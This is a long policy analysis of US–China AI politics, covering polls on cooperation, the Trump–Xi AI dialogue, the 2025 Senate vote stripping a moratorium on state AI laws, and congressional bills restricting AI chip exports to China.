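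Between 60 and 64 percent of respondents found the arguments against the treaty convincing, including that such weapons might reduce civilian casualties and that restraint could give an advantage to enemies who used them. Between 74 and 81 percent found the arguments in favour convincing, including that the risk of the weapons getting out of control is too high. In the end, 74 percent supported the treaty, including 75 percent of Republicans and 77 percent of Democrats. The American government opposed such a ban at the time.

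The Maryland question comes closest to the shared-threat framing. It mentioned loss of control, proposed a treaty that would bind every country that signed, and included the concern that enemies would not hold back. Some doubt remains because respondents came from opt-in panels, the treaty covered weapons and not commercial systems, and the published summary does not mention China. Support was also lower than the 81 percent the same researchers found in March 2024.

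In a newer poll that did name China, YouGov surveyed 1,000 registered voters on 10–14 September 2026 for NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, and ReThink Media. 余 (Yu Donghui) writes in *八成美國人贊成美中AI安全合作*, a Chinese-language report on the poll, that 85 percent preferred working with China to reduce AI risks over winning the AI race as fast as possible. Seventy-nine percent said that cooperating with China against catastrophic threats, including those from AI, served American national security. Democrats were clearly more supportive than Republicans, but about three quarters of Republicans were also in favour. The sponsors have an interest in the result, and the cooperative answer also promised to manage AI "responsibly", which few people would oppose.

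| Poll | What respondents considered | Republicans in favour | Democrats in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, May 2026 | Trump forcing China to accept American AI rules | 77% | Not surveyed |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Coordinating with other countries instead of acting independently | About 40% | About 60% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Coordinating with allies on standards | 49% | 55% |
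| Program for Public Consultation, July–August 2025 | A treaty banning autonomous weapons, with an agency to enforce it | 75% | 77% |
| NTI and ReThink Media, September 2026 | Working with China to reduce AI risks | About 75% | Higher than Republicans |

Republicans supported an agreement with a rival, on American terms, far more than they supported coordination with allies. Hostility to China therefore cannot explain why so few of them chose coordination in the Fox poll. The word "coordinate" suggests that foreign governments would have a say over American rules, and the poll offered independence as an attractive alternative. The Maryland treaty did not raise that worry as directly, because it covered a specific and frightening weapon and would be enforced against everyone. Trump's name probably raised the figure in the Morning Consult survey. It might well have lowered support among Democrats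 if the survey had asked them, because 67 percent of all adults disapproved of his handling of AI in the AP-NORC poll that the Los Angeles Times published.

In the same week as the YouGov survey, POLITICO released a poll in which respondents were split on whether to slow AI down and potentially fall behind other countries, as Goddard reported. In the YouGov survey, 85 percent chose working with China over racing. One difference is that a country that slows down alone may lose its lead, a fear that doesn't arise if people imagine China slowing down too. This may be the main political attraction of presenting AI as a shared threat, since it answers the racing argument without asking voters to care less about China. But voters must believe China would do its part, and nothing in the published account of the YouGov survey suggests that respondents heard reasons to doubt it.

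Voters can also be wary of China and still want to work with other governments. In YouGov's survey, 46 percent of people aged 65 and over thought the United States should see China as a rival in developing AI, compared with 15 percent of those under 30. Yet in the Fox poll, older voters favoured coordination by 54 percent to 45, while younger voters were divided. These results don't support a firm conclusion, because the Fox question did not mention China.

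These polls measure support for an agreement, but none tests whether hearing about a shared danger increases it. Only Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 experiment came close, and its articles about the risk of war did not clearly raise support for cooperating with China.

### One dialogue with two names

Senate Democrats had asked for an agreement before Trump announced one. Shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in late September 2026, Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, and 16 other Democratic senators urged the president to negotiate guardrails and global standards for the most advanced models, according to the U.S. Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. They wanted common testing rules and asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in development, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety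 pact with China* (2026).

On 25 September the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", which the Chinese State Council called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from the news site ChinaTechNews.com, quotes the two statements, which are otherwise almost identical. The governments would exchange views on risks and benefits, hold another exchange by November (in November, according to China), and set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents.

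Trump had recently begun to call AI "super intelligence" because he dislikes the usual name. Researchers use that term only for AI far more capable than people. The White House said the two leaders had agreed on the name, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the term does not appear in the passage that ChinaTechNews.com quotes from the Chinese statement. A reader of the American text could therefore think that Beijing had agreed to discuss AI far more capable than people, when it had agreed to discuss AI in general.

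The promises were modest, and Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described larger aims in a speech on 10 November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

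Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of the meeting promised greater cooperation on AI, though The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that the leaders announced no major breakthrough. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

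Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be able to launch major military actions on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The governments would also have to decide which actions count as major and how much human involvement is enough.

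The military understanding addresses one way Rendall and colleagues think a race could lead to war, which is that governments might hand nuclear launch decisions to AI. They mention the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating such decisions. The understanding does little about a commercial system that escapes its developers, the accident central to the shared-threat argument. Xi's phrase about human control could cover both risks.

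Trump went further on 20 November, telling reporters that the technology "may be too super" and that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, called this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China. Trump gave no details of the guardrails or of when the two governments would negotiate them. He was due to see Xi again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

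Trump has also declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The two positions fit polls of Republican voters fairly well, most of whom like the idea of Trump making a deal with China and dislike the idea of coordinating with the rest of the world.

The administration also still made the racing and denial arguments. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent praised the military understanding, but said in the same interview that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

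IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* (2026) describes how senators split in September over the talks with Xi, disagreeing about trade, AI, religious freedom and China's treatment of its critics abroad. Some Democrats want far more than a dialogue. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, called in late November for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, without waiting for 2027. She was responding to an essay by Meta's chief AI officer about losing control, not to the summit.

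If Trump negotiates guardrails, Republican voters will hear the shared-threat argument from the person best placed to persuade them, and polls taken before November may understate their support. That support could fall just as quickly if the talks fail and he blames Beijing. MAGA Republicans are the most likely to notice if he does, since most would rather limit China's power than cooperate with it.

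### Whether China would cheat or use the talks to catch up

Critics of an agreement doubt that China would honour it. A country that keeps a limit while its rival breaks it gives up its lead without becoming safer. Supporters reply that a government has less to gain from secretly skipping AI safety work than from hiding missiles, because skipping it endangers its own people as well as everyone else.

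That reply is good only if Chinese leaders take the danger seriously. A government that thought it exaggerated would see a chance to overtake the United States at little risk, and Xi gives up nothing by talking publicly about human control. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not seem to be racing for superintelligence, but they qualify this with "at any rate in public". A better reply starts with promises that do not depend on good faith. If China ignored an incident channel, Americans would be no worse off than without one, provided they did not relax because it existed. A pause would depend on China complying, so the 17 senators who asked Trump to consider one would need to explain how it could be verified before many Republicans joined them.

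Others worry that China would use the talks to catch up. Discussions about testing could reveal what American models can do, and a mutual slowdown would help whichever country was behind. But a government can explain how it tests for dangerous behaviour without handing over model weights or chips, and talking to Beijing did not stop Washington from imposing new chip restrictions. American agencies already accuse Chinese companies of copying American models through ordinary accounts, which does not depend on talks. The worry is more serious for alignment research, because methods that keep a system obedient can also make it a better product or weapon.

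In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed a different order of events, in which the United States would first get well ahead, then spend part of its lead on making AI safe and negotiate international rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this plan assumes both that China would not attack while it still could and that Washington would use its lead for safety. They say the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would be properly aligned. Trump has since promised joint guardrails, which slightly weakens that last objection, although the promise has no content yet.

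China has reasons to be suspicious too. The Americans who invite it to discuss a common danger also say they intend to stay ahead and restrict the chips it needs. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, China's Commerce Ministry threatened to retaliate against the new restrictions.

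## The 2025 Senate vote on state AI laws

In the summer of 2025 the racing argument failed to persuade politicians who should have been among the most receptive to it. Senator Ted Cruz wanted Congress to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, and he warned fellow Republicans that removing it from the president's tax and spending bill would be "a massive gift to communist China". On 1 July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, and Cruz voted with the majority. But the count exaggerates the opposition, because a day earlier the moratorium had seemed likely to survive in a shorter form. Its opponents also talked much more about children, musicians and states' rights than about dangerous AI.

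### From a ban to a condition on broadband money

On 22 May 2025, the House voted 215 to 214 to pass the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which included a moratorium that would have kept states from enforcing most laws that regulate AI. Cruz had suggested the idea at a hearing earlier that month, where OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told him it was hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*).

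The House vote is weak evidence of what members thought of the moratorium, because they had to accept or reject the whole bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, voted for the bill and later said she had not known it contained the moratorium, which she condemned as a violation of states' rights.

Supporters put the moratorium in a budget bill so that it could pass the Senate with a simple majority, under a process called reconciliation. Most other bills need 60 votes to overcome delaying tactics. But the Byrd Rule keeps provisions that mainly concern something other than the budget out of reconciliation bills, as the law firm Covington explains on its blog Inside Privacy. Cruz therefore added $500 million to a federal programme of broadband grants, on the condition that states wanting a share stop enforcing their AI laws. The parliamentarian, who advises the Senate on its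 rules, accepted this version.

Senators disagreed about how much money was at stake. Cruz said it was only the new $500 million, which averages less than $10 million a state and which California or New York could easily have refused. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on his committee, said the condition could apply to all $42.45 billion in the programme. Cruz was still denying this on 30 June, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025).

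The last version of the text, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), partly supports each of them. A state that took none of the new money could keep regulating AI. But if a state took some and then broke the condition, federal officials could cancel "grant funds awarded" to it, and the clause did not limit cancellation to the new funds.

| Version | Length | States affected | State laws it would spare |
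|---|---|---|---|
| House, May 2025 | 10 years | All | Laws that make AI easier to use, and general laws that treat AI like other technology |
| Cruz, June 2025 | 10 years | Those taking the new broadband money | Much the same |
| Blackburn and Cruz, end of June 2025 | 5 years | Those taking the new broadband money | The same, with named examples such as child safety, deceptive business practices and artists' voices and likenesses, if the burden on AI was not "undue" |

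### How the compromise collapsed

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee led the Republican resistance. Her state had passed the ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy a musician's voice without consent. She sent a letter to the majority leader, John Thune, on 25 June, which Hawley also signed, according to people who spoke to The Texas Tribune (2025). The newspaper listed Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin among the other determined opponents.

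Two days later, 17 Republican governors, a majority of the party's governors, asked Congress to remove the provision. Their states had 32 of the 53 Republican senators. Republican senators from states such as Arkansas and Utah therefore heard warnings about Beijing from Cruz and about their states' laws from their own governors.

Over the weekend Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a five-year moratorium, which Cruz said Trump had called "a terrific agreement". Axios (2025) reported that advocacy groups quickly attacked what they called a loophole that would remove Tennessee's protections for children and artists. The compromise spared such laws only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, so a company sued under one could have argued that the law failed this test. Blackburn backed out on the evening of 30 June, saying the provision could still let Big Tech exploit "kids,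 creators, and conservatives" (Washington Examiner, *Republican deal to limit AI regulations in GOP megabill falls apart*). She joined Cantwell in proposing to strike the whole section.

The laws that Blackburn and Cruz had said would be safe from the compromise did not include rules on testing powerful models, guarding them against theft or reporting accidents. Less than three weeks earlier, New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act, which sets safety rules for developers of the most advanced systems. Under the compromise, a state that took the new money almost certainly could not have enforced such a law. Blackburn had earlier proposed a two-year pause of her own, and she accepted the compromise for about a day. If it had satisfied groups worried about children and musicians, the Senate might have suspended state rules on catastrophic risks with little argument.

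Cruz withdrew the compromise on the Senate floor in the early hours of 1 July. He said that many of his colleagues would prefer not to vote on the matter and suggested adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which records no names. Blackburn asked for a roll call. (The official record files the vote under 30 June because Monday's session ran through the night, but senators voted shortly after 4 a.m. on Tuesday.)

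Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, cast the only vote to keep the moratorium. He opposed the wider bill and had said on Sunday that his decision not to seek re-election left him free "to call balls and strikes", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. He did not speak before the vote on the moratorium, so his reasons are unclear. Later that day the Senate passed the bill without the moratorium, with Vice President Vance breaking a 50–50 tie, and Trump signed it on 4 July.

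### Who talked about China

Supporters of the moratorium relied on the racing argument. In an interview that The Daily BS (2025) republished, Cruz said that if the United States lost the race, China would dominate the economy for a generation. Speaker Johnson said that 50 states "hyper-regulating AI" had implications for national security. A statement collected in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* said that state-by-state rules were holding the country back against China. After the vote, Daniel Castro of the Washington think tank ITIF told StateScoop that America could not win while conflicting state laws "shackle" its companies.

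Cruz also gave Republicans a reason that had nothing to do with China, perhaps because he doubted that the China argument would be enough. He said that Democratic states would use AI laws to impose left-wing views on race and gender. In his floor speech, he listed teachers' union leaders and transgender groups alongside Beijing among those who hated the deal, but he left out the 17 governors.

Opponents mostly talked about people in their own states. Blackburn told the Senate that Congress had failed to pass laws on online privacy or on AI copies of artists, while the states were protecting children and entertainers. Cantwell spoke of robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, is suing the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. She wrote that the moratorium would let companies sell dangerous products with no accountability.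 The Markup (2025) reported that Arkansas Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, who led the governors' campaign, celebrated the result on social media as a way to "take on big tech".

In their letter to Thune and Johnson, the Republican governors (2025) accepted that AI dominance was the next front in industrial competition with "adversaries like Communist China". They noted that states had already barred companies tied to the Chinese Communist Party from owning farmland or property near military bases, but argued that America should not sacrifice its people's health, safety and prosperity in this fight. They were defending themselves against the charge of being soft on China, and did not claim that state AI laws would make the country safer from it.

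None of the main letters or floor speeches made a national security case against the moratorium, such as arguing that state rules would keep American models out of Chinese hands. An opponent may have done so elsewhere, but the argument was not prominent. Democrats did invoke China on other subjects that night. Ron Wyden of Oregon called the bill's cuts to clean energy "a surrender to China", and his motion failed 47 to 53 with no Republican votes. Cantwell raised national security in a speech on the bill, but her concern was the sale of radio frequencies, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Shines a Light on the Ugly in Republicans’ Big Beautiful Bill*.

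National security is an awkward argument for state AI laws because counter-espionage is the federal government's job. A senator who becomes convinced that AI is a national security matter has a reason to want Washington in charge, and Johnson was using national security to argue for federal control. Advocates who want federal testing, as Hawley and Blumenthal do, can safely emphasise foreign spies, but those who want to protect California's or New York's rules may find that the same message strengthens the case for overriding them.

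### How much a 99 to 1 vote can show

The argument that America must race China did not outweigh Republican senators' concerns about their own states. The chairman of the responsible committee made the argument as strongly as he could, the Speaker agreed, and the president approved the compromise. Axios (2025) reported that Republicans still objected because they valued their states' AI laws and worried about losing broadband grants. Abiri treats the moratorium as the high point of the idea that rules must be removed so that America can beat China. The moratorium's defeat suggests that this idea persuades Republican legislators less than it persuades the White House.

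The vote does not show how many senators wanted to keep state AI laws, much less how many cared about AI safety. Counting the senators who opposed the moratorium before the outcome was settled, or who sponsored its removal, gives a better estimate of support for state laws. The five Republicans in that group are Blackburn, Hawley, Paul, Johnson and Susan Collins of Maine, whom Inside Privacy names as part of the group behind the final amendment. If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus had joined them, the result would have been 52 to 48, one vote more than the 51 needed.

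By that count, a vote on the ten-year version would have been close. If Blackburn had stuck to the compromise and brought one more opponent with her, the attempt to strike it would have failed. Cruz's claim that the deal "would have passed easily" is hard to check, but it is more plausible than it looks from the final tally.

The remaining Republicans, including Cruz, had little reason to vote for a provision that could no longer pass. Some conservatives objected to it, and party leaders needed nearly every Republican for the wider bill. Voting to strip it also would not hurt a senator with voters worried about AI. The governors also objected that Congress was burying the provision in a huge bill without a public debate, an objection that even someone who favours a single national standard could share.

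Many opponents also wanted to beat China. The governors said they supported Trump's "vision of American AI dominance", and Cantwell wanted a federal framework that speeds up American leadership while protecting consumers. They rejected one conclusion that Cruz drew from the race. A senator could vote with them and still oppose mandatory federal tests for the same reason as Cruz.

### What voters thought

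Republican voters were also more open to regulation than the moratorium's supporters assumed. In April 2025, the month before the House vote, Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst polled a nationally representative sample. They found that 58 percent of respondents, with 66 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans, agreed that the government should strictly regulate AI. Sixty percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans believed AI would threaten the future of humanity.

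The researchers conclude that the parties are "of one mind" on regulation, which overstates the agreement given the 12-point gap between them. They add that party had no significant effect once they controlled for ideology, race, income and other characteristics. But ideology and party are so closely linked that controlling for ideology removes much of the difference between Republicans and Democrats. The gap without those controls matters more to a senator, because it includes the effect of Republican voters' conservative views. The question also mentioned no drawbacks and did not ask who should write the rules, so the poll is good evidence of unease about AI but weak evidence of opposition to preemption.

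Only 16 percent of likely voters in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey would bar states from regulating AI.

| Who should make AI rules | All voters | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States, until Congress passes a law | 50% | 54% | 47% | 48% |
| States, with no end date | 20% | 19% | 20% | 22% |
| States barred entirely | 16% | 16% | 20% | 11% |
| Not sure | 14% | 11% | 13% | 19% |

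The four-point gap between the parties on barring states is well within the margin of error. The institute adds the first two rows and says that 70 percent want states to keep some authority. Adding the first and third rows instead gives 66 percent who would accept an end to state rules, either now or after Congress acts. Most voters reject preemption with nothing to replace the state laws.

Blackburn took the same position when she left the deal, saying that Congress could not block the states until it had passed its own laws on children's safety and privacy. The poll therefore supports people like Jay Obernolte, who has worked on preemption and also wrote a broad federal bill, more than people who want no rules at all. It fits POLITICO's finding that few Trump voters want Washington to leave AI to the market. The institute's summary of this question does not mention China, so adding the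 argument about racing China might have raised the 16 percent.

### Later attempts at preemption

Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised in July 2025 to keep working for preemption. House Republican leaders tried again in November through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Trump backed them, writing on social media that China would easily catch up without one federal standard in the United States.

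Arguments about China suit a defence bill, but the opposition was similar to June's. Hawley, Greene and Sanders spoke out against the moratorium, according to a news report reposted by Spiegelstuff (2025). Bloomberg Government reported objections from Utah's Spencer Cox and Florida's Ron DeSantis, who had not signed the June letter. On 26 November Matsui (2025), a California Democrat in the House, and her co-signatories wrote to the leaders of both parties opposing any revival of the moratorium. Unlike the budget bill, the defence bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, and therefore some Democratic support. Congress passed it in December without the provision.

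Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an executive order in December 2025 that described a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI. It told officials to identify state laws that conflict with federal policy, challenge them in court and withhold some federal money from states that keep them. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the administration depended on judges and on the same kind of financial pressure that Cruz had tried. The order also asked for a proposed federal law that would leave state child-safety rules alone, evidently because concern about those rules had defeated the moratorium.

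The White House's plan of March 2026 put more weight on national security, while Sacks went on making the racing argument.

| Attempt | Use of the China or security argument | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, May–July 2025 | Cruz: removing the moratorium is a gift to China | Senate stripped it, 99–1 |
| Defence bill, November–December 2025 | Trump: China will catch up without one standard | Left out |
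| Executive order, December 2025 | A race with adversaries | Signed; depends on lawsuits and funding |
| White House plan, March 2026 | AI development has national security implications | Not law by the end of November 2026 |

These outcomes cannot be attributed to rejection of the China argument alone. Federalism, distrust of technology companies and the lack of a federal substitute also played a part. Supporters used the China argument in every attempt, so there is no attempt without it for comparison. It did not win over the Republican governors, even when supporters pursued the measure through a defence bill and the president made the argument himself.

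Preemption will be harder to pass from January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. In Shenzhen, Trump promised joint guardrails with Xi, which has also made it more awkward for him to argue that American rules help Beijing. Republicans could still win Democratic votes by combining preemption with strong federal rules, a trade that half of voters appear ready to accept. Arguments about China may win more support for those federal rules than they have for the ban on state laws.

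## The dispute over selling AI chips to China

The denial argument ought to be at its strongest on chips. Limiting sales to China places no requirements on American AI developers, and in American Compass's poll two thirds of Republicans and half of Democrats wanted to end the sales altogether. But in December 2025 Congress dropped a mild restriction, and Trump let China buy a better chip than before. A year later, but only after a spy scandal at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, congressional leaders had agreed to add three tougher bills to the annual defence bill, none of which would require American developers to test their models.

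### Who decides what China can buy

Companies train AI models on large numbers of specialised chips. OpenAI and Anthropic both use Nvidia chips, according to Hindustan Times' *US lawmakers push tougher AI chip export curbs on China*. A government can control chips more easily than software or ideas because few companies make them and exporters have to ship them across a border.

The Commerce Department can allow or block exports of advanced chips without consulting Congress, as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* explains. Exporters apply to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security for a licence, which officials either refuse by default (a "presumption of denial") or decide on the merits of each application ("case-by-case review"). Moving a chip from one standard to the other takes only a new rule, so a president can reopen the Chinese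 market without a vote.

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that he would allow Nvidia to sell China the H200, a chip far more powerful than those it could previously sell there. He would also allow sales of a comparable chip from Nvidia's rival AMD, with the government taking a 25 percent fee in return, according to JD Supra (2026). In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved these chips, and weaker ones, to case-by-case review. Chinese buyers had to screen their customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips' performance and security before export. No federal law requires a similar test of American AI models before release.

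The rule covered only chips exported from the United States. License applications for chips sent from other countries or transferred within China still faced a presumption of denial, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

### Approvals without deliveries

Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the licensing records on 19 November 2026. According to *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and the bureau had approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. Lau and colleagues report that the approvals, which ran to 11 May, included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The Pentagon classes both as Chinese military companies.

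By May, however, Nvidia and AMD had delivered none of the chips the bureau had approved. In August, Nvidia said its revenue from Chinese data centres was close to zero, and it later said it had stopped selling H200s to China. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Nvidia made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October, and that figure may include some H200s. Even so, the decision that China hawks attacked for a year seems to have led to few legal sales of H200s to China.

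Chinese reluctance may be one reason. Sacks was already saying that China was "rejecting" the H200 when the bureau issued its rule (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*).

### Two plans for beating China

Both sides say their policy is the one that beats China. Supporters of sales want Chinese companies to depend on American chips, so that Chinese chipmakers earn less and have a harder time catching up. In a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said that selling Nvidia's H200 chip under conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued that American companies need to compete in the Chinese market.

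Opponents of the sales want the widest possible lead over China. Mast said the chips had nothing to do with children's video games and that the issue was "the future of military warfare". In July 2026, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, announced a bill that would order the Commerce Department to write an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy" for winning the race against Communist China (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026).

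The H200 episode weakens the case for selling chips to China, because China cannot become dependent on chips it does not buy. It also creates problems for opponents of sales. If Chinese companies refuse the H200, banning it has little effect on them. And if Beijing did turn the chip down, Chinese leaders may agree with supporters of sales that dependence on Nvidia would be a weakness for China.

### The bills

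The first attempt to limit sales, the GAIN AI Act, would have required chipmakers to offer their powerful chips to American customers before selling them to China or other countries under an arms embargo, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025). It would not have banned any sales. Banks offered it with Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, as an amendment to the defence bill (Congressional Record, 2025).

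Sacks urged Senate Republicans to drop the GAIN AI Act. The administration worried that it would undermine a strategy of flooding global markets and conflict with recent chip deals with China, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). The Senate kept the act in its defence bill, which it passed by 77 votes to 20 in October, as Ripon Advance's *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (2025) reports. That vote is poor evidence of senators' views on chips, because it covered the whole defence budget. The House had already passed its version without the act, and in December negotiators left it out of the final bill. Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* reports that Nvidia and the White House had opposed the act. Banks later said that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill.

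The bills of 2026 went further. Each targets one or more of the ways Chinese companies get computing power: buying chips, smuggling them, renting them in foreign data centres, or making their own.

| Bill | Sponsors | What it would do | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Banks (R), Warren (D) | Give American buyers first call on powerful chips | In the Senate's 2025 defence bill; negotiators dropped it |
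| AI Overwatch Act | Mast (R) in the House; Banks (R) and Warren (D) in the Senate | Ban sales of the best chips to China for a period, let Congress review licences, limit remote access | House committee, 42–2; leaders agreed to add it to the defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Huizenga (R), Foster (D) | Require location tracking or inventory checks for exported chips | House committee, 42–0; leaders agreed to add it to the defence bill |
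| Match Act | Ricketts (R), with Democratic support | Press allies to stop selling China chipmaking equipment | Leaders agreed to add it to the defence bill |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Rounds (R), Warner (D) | Pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected | Passed the Senate |

The Chip Security Act got its unanimous committee vote after its sponsors softened it. The March 2026 version did not require companies to build in tracking technology or a remote off switch, and it let the commerce secretary waive some rules that might hurt American competitiveness, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The chip industry's association, to which Nvidia belongs, still called the tracking rules "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, the Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him that tracking was feasible.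 They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

### Republicans against the White House

Republicans broke most openly with the administration over Mast's AI Overwatch Act, which fifteen of them co-sponsored. Sacks endorsed a social media post that said the bill "handicaps Trump's ability to strategically position the USA favorably against China" and blamed it on "Never Trumpers" and former Obama and Biden staff. Mast replied that Sacks could advise the president to sell H200 chips to China, but added, "I advise the opposite."

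Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that the committee approved the bill on 21 January 2026 by 42 votes to 2, with two Republicans, Andy Barr of Kentucky and Rich McCormick of Georgia, voting against it. Darrell Issa, a California Republican, voted present and complained that the bill would make lawmakers act as a regulator, which he said Congress was not good at. MS NOW's *Bucking Trump, House committee OKs bill to check sales of AI chips* notes that the Republican hawks had allies among AI sceptics in the MAGA movement who distrust the president's closeness to technology companies.

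But Republicans did not want to rebuke Trump directly. Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, proposed adding a statement that selling H200s to China endangers national security, and the committee rejected it along party lines. Mast presented his bill as a continuation of Trump's own limits and said he had used technical help from the administration.

Democrats wanted to go further than Mast's bill. Gregory Meeks of New York, the senior Democrat on the committee, had a bill to ban H200 sales outright, but it had not received a committee vote. He supported Mast's bill as a way to delay the sales and give Congress a say. Democrats also had a partisan reason to back it because it would take power from Trump's Commerce Department, so their support is not a reliable measure of how much they fear China.

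### The scandal that moved the bills

MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its defence bill in July 2026 on a largely party-line vote, while the Senate could not agree to begin debate. On 29 October The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials believed a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for smuggling Nvidia chips to China. Huang admitted an affair and resigned on 12 November, but returned 11 days later after Trump and Vice President Vance pressed Nvidia's board. China's foreign ministry called the espionage claims unfounded.

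Within days, sponsors from both parties cited the scandal as a reason to add their bills to the defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The White House added language to the AI Overwatch Act against Chinese use of American chips in foreign data centres, but did not endorse the bills. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the three bills needed to enter the final package. Eastland writes that this made them much more likely to become law, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

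The scandal was only one cause of the shift. Two of the bills had left committee almost unopposed, and Democrats had just won both chambers. But Banks and Warren had made much the same case a year earlier and lost, when Nvidia was respected and had the president's support. Nvidia has since become more accommodating. It said on 30 November that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use software that can track its chips.

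The bills also don't ban the H200, the chip that started the dispute. Eastland says the AI Overwatch Act would block Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. (Lau and colleagues describe a November draft with a permanent ban on the most advanced chips.) Trump has repeatedly said that China should not have Blackwells, so that part of the act would mainly matter if he changed his mind. Congress could block other licences through a joint resolution, but the president could veto it.

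### What safety advocates gained

The safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation backed the GAIN AI Act. So did Microsoft, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025). The act's main purpose was to give American customers chips before foreign buyers and keep the country's advantage in the AI race. Microsoft stood to benefit because it buys AI chips. The safety group had less to gain, because the act would have helped American companies get more computing power without setting conditions on how they used it. The group had to lobby the White House separately for compulsory testing.

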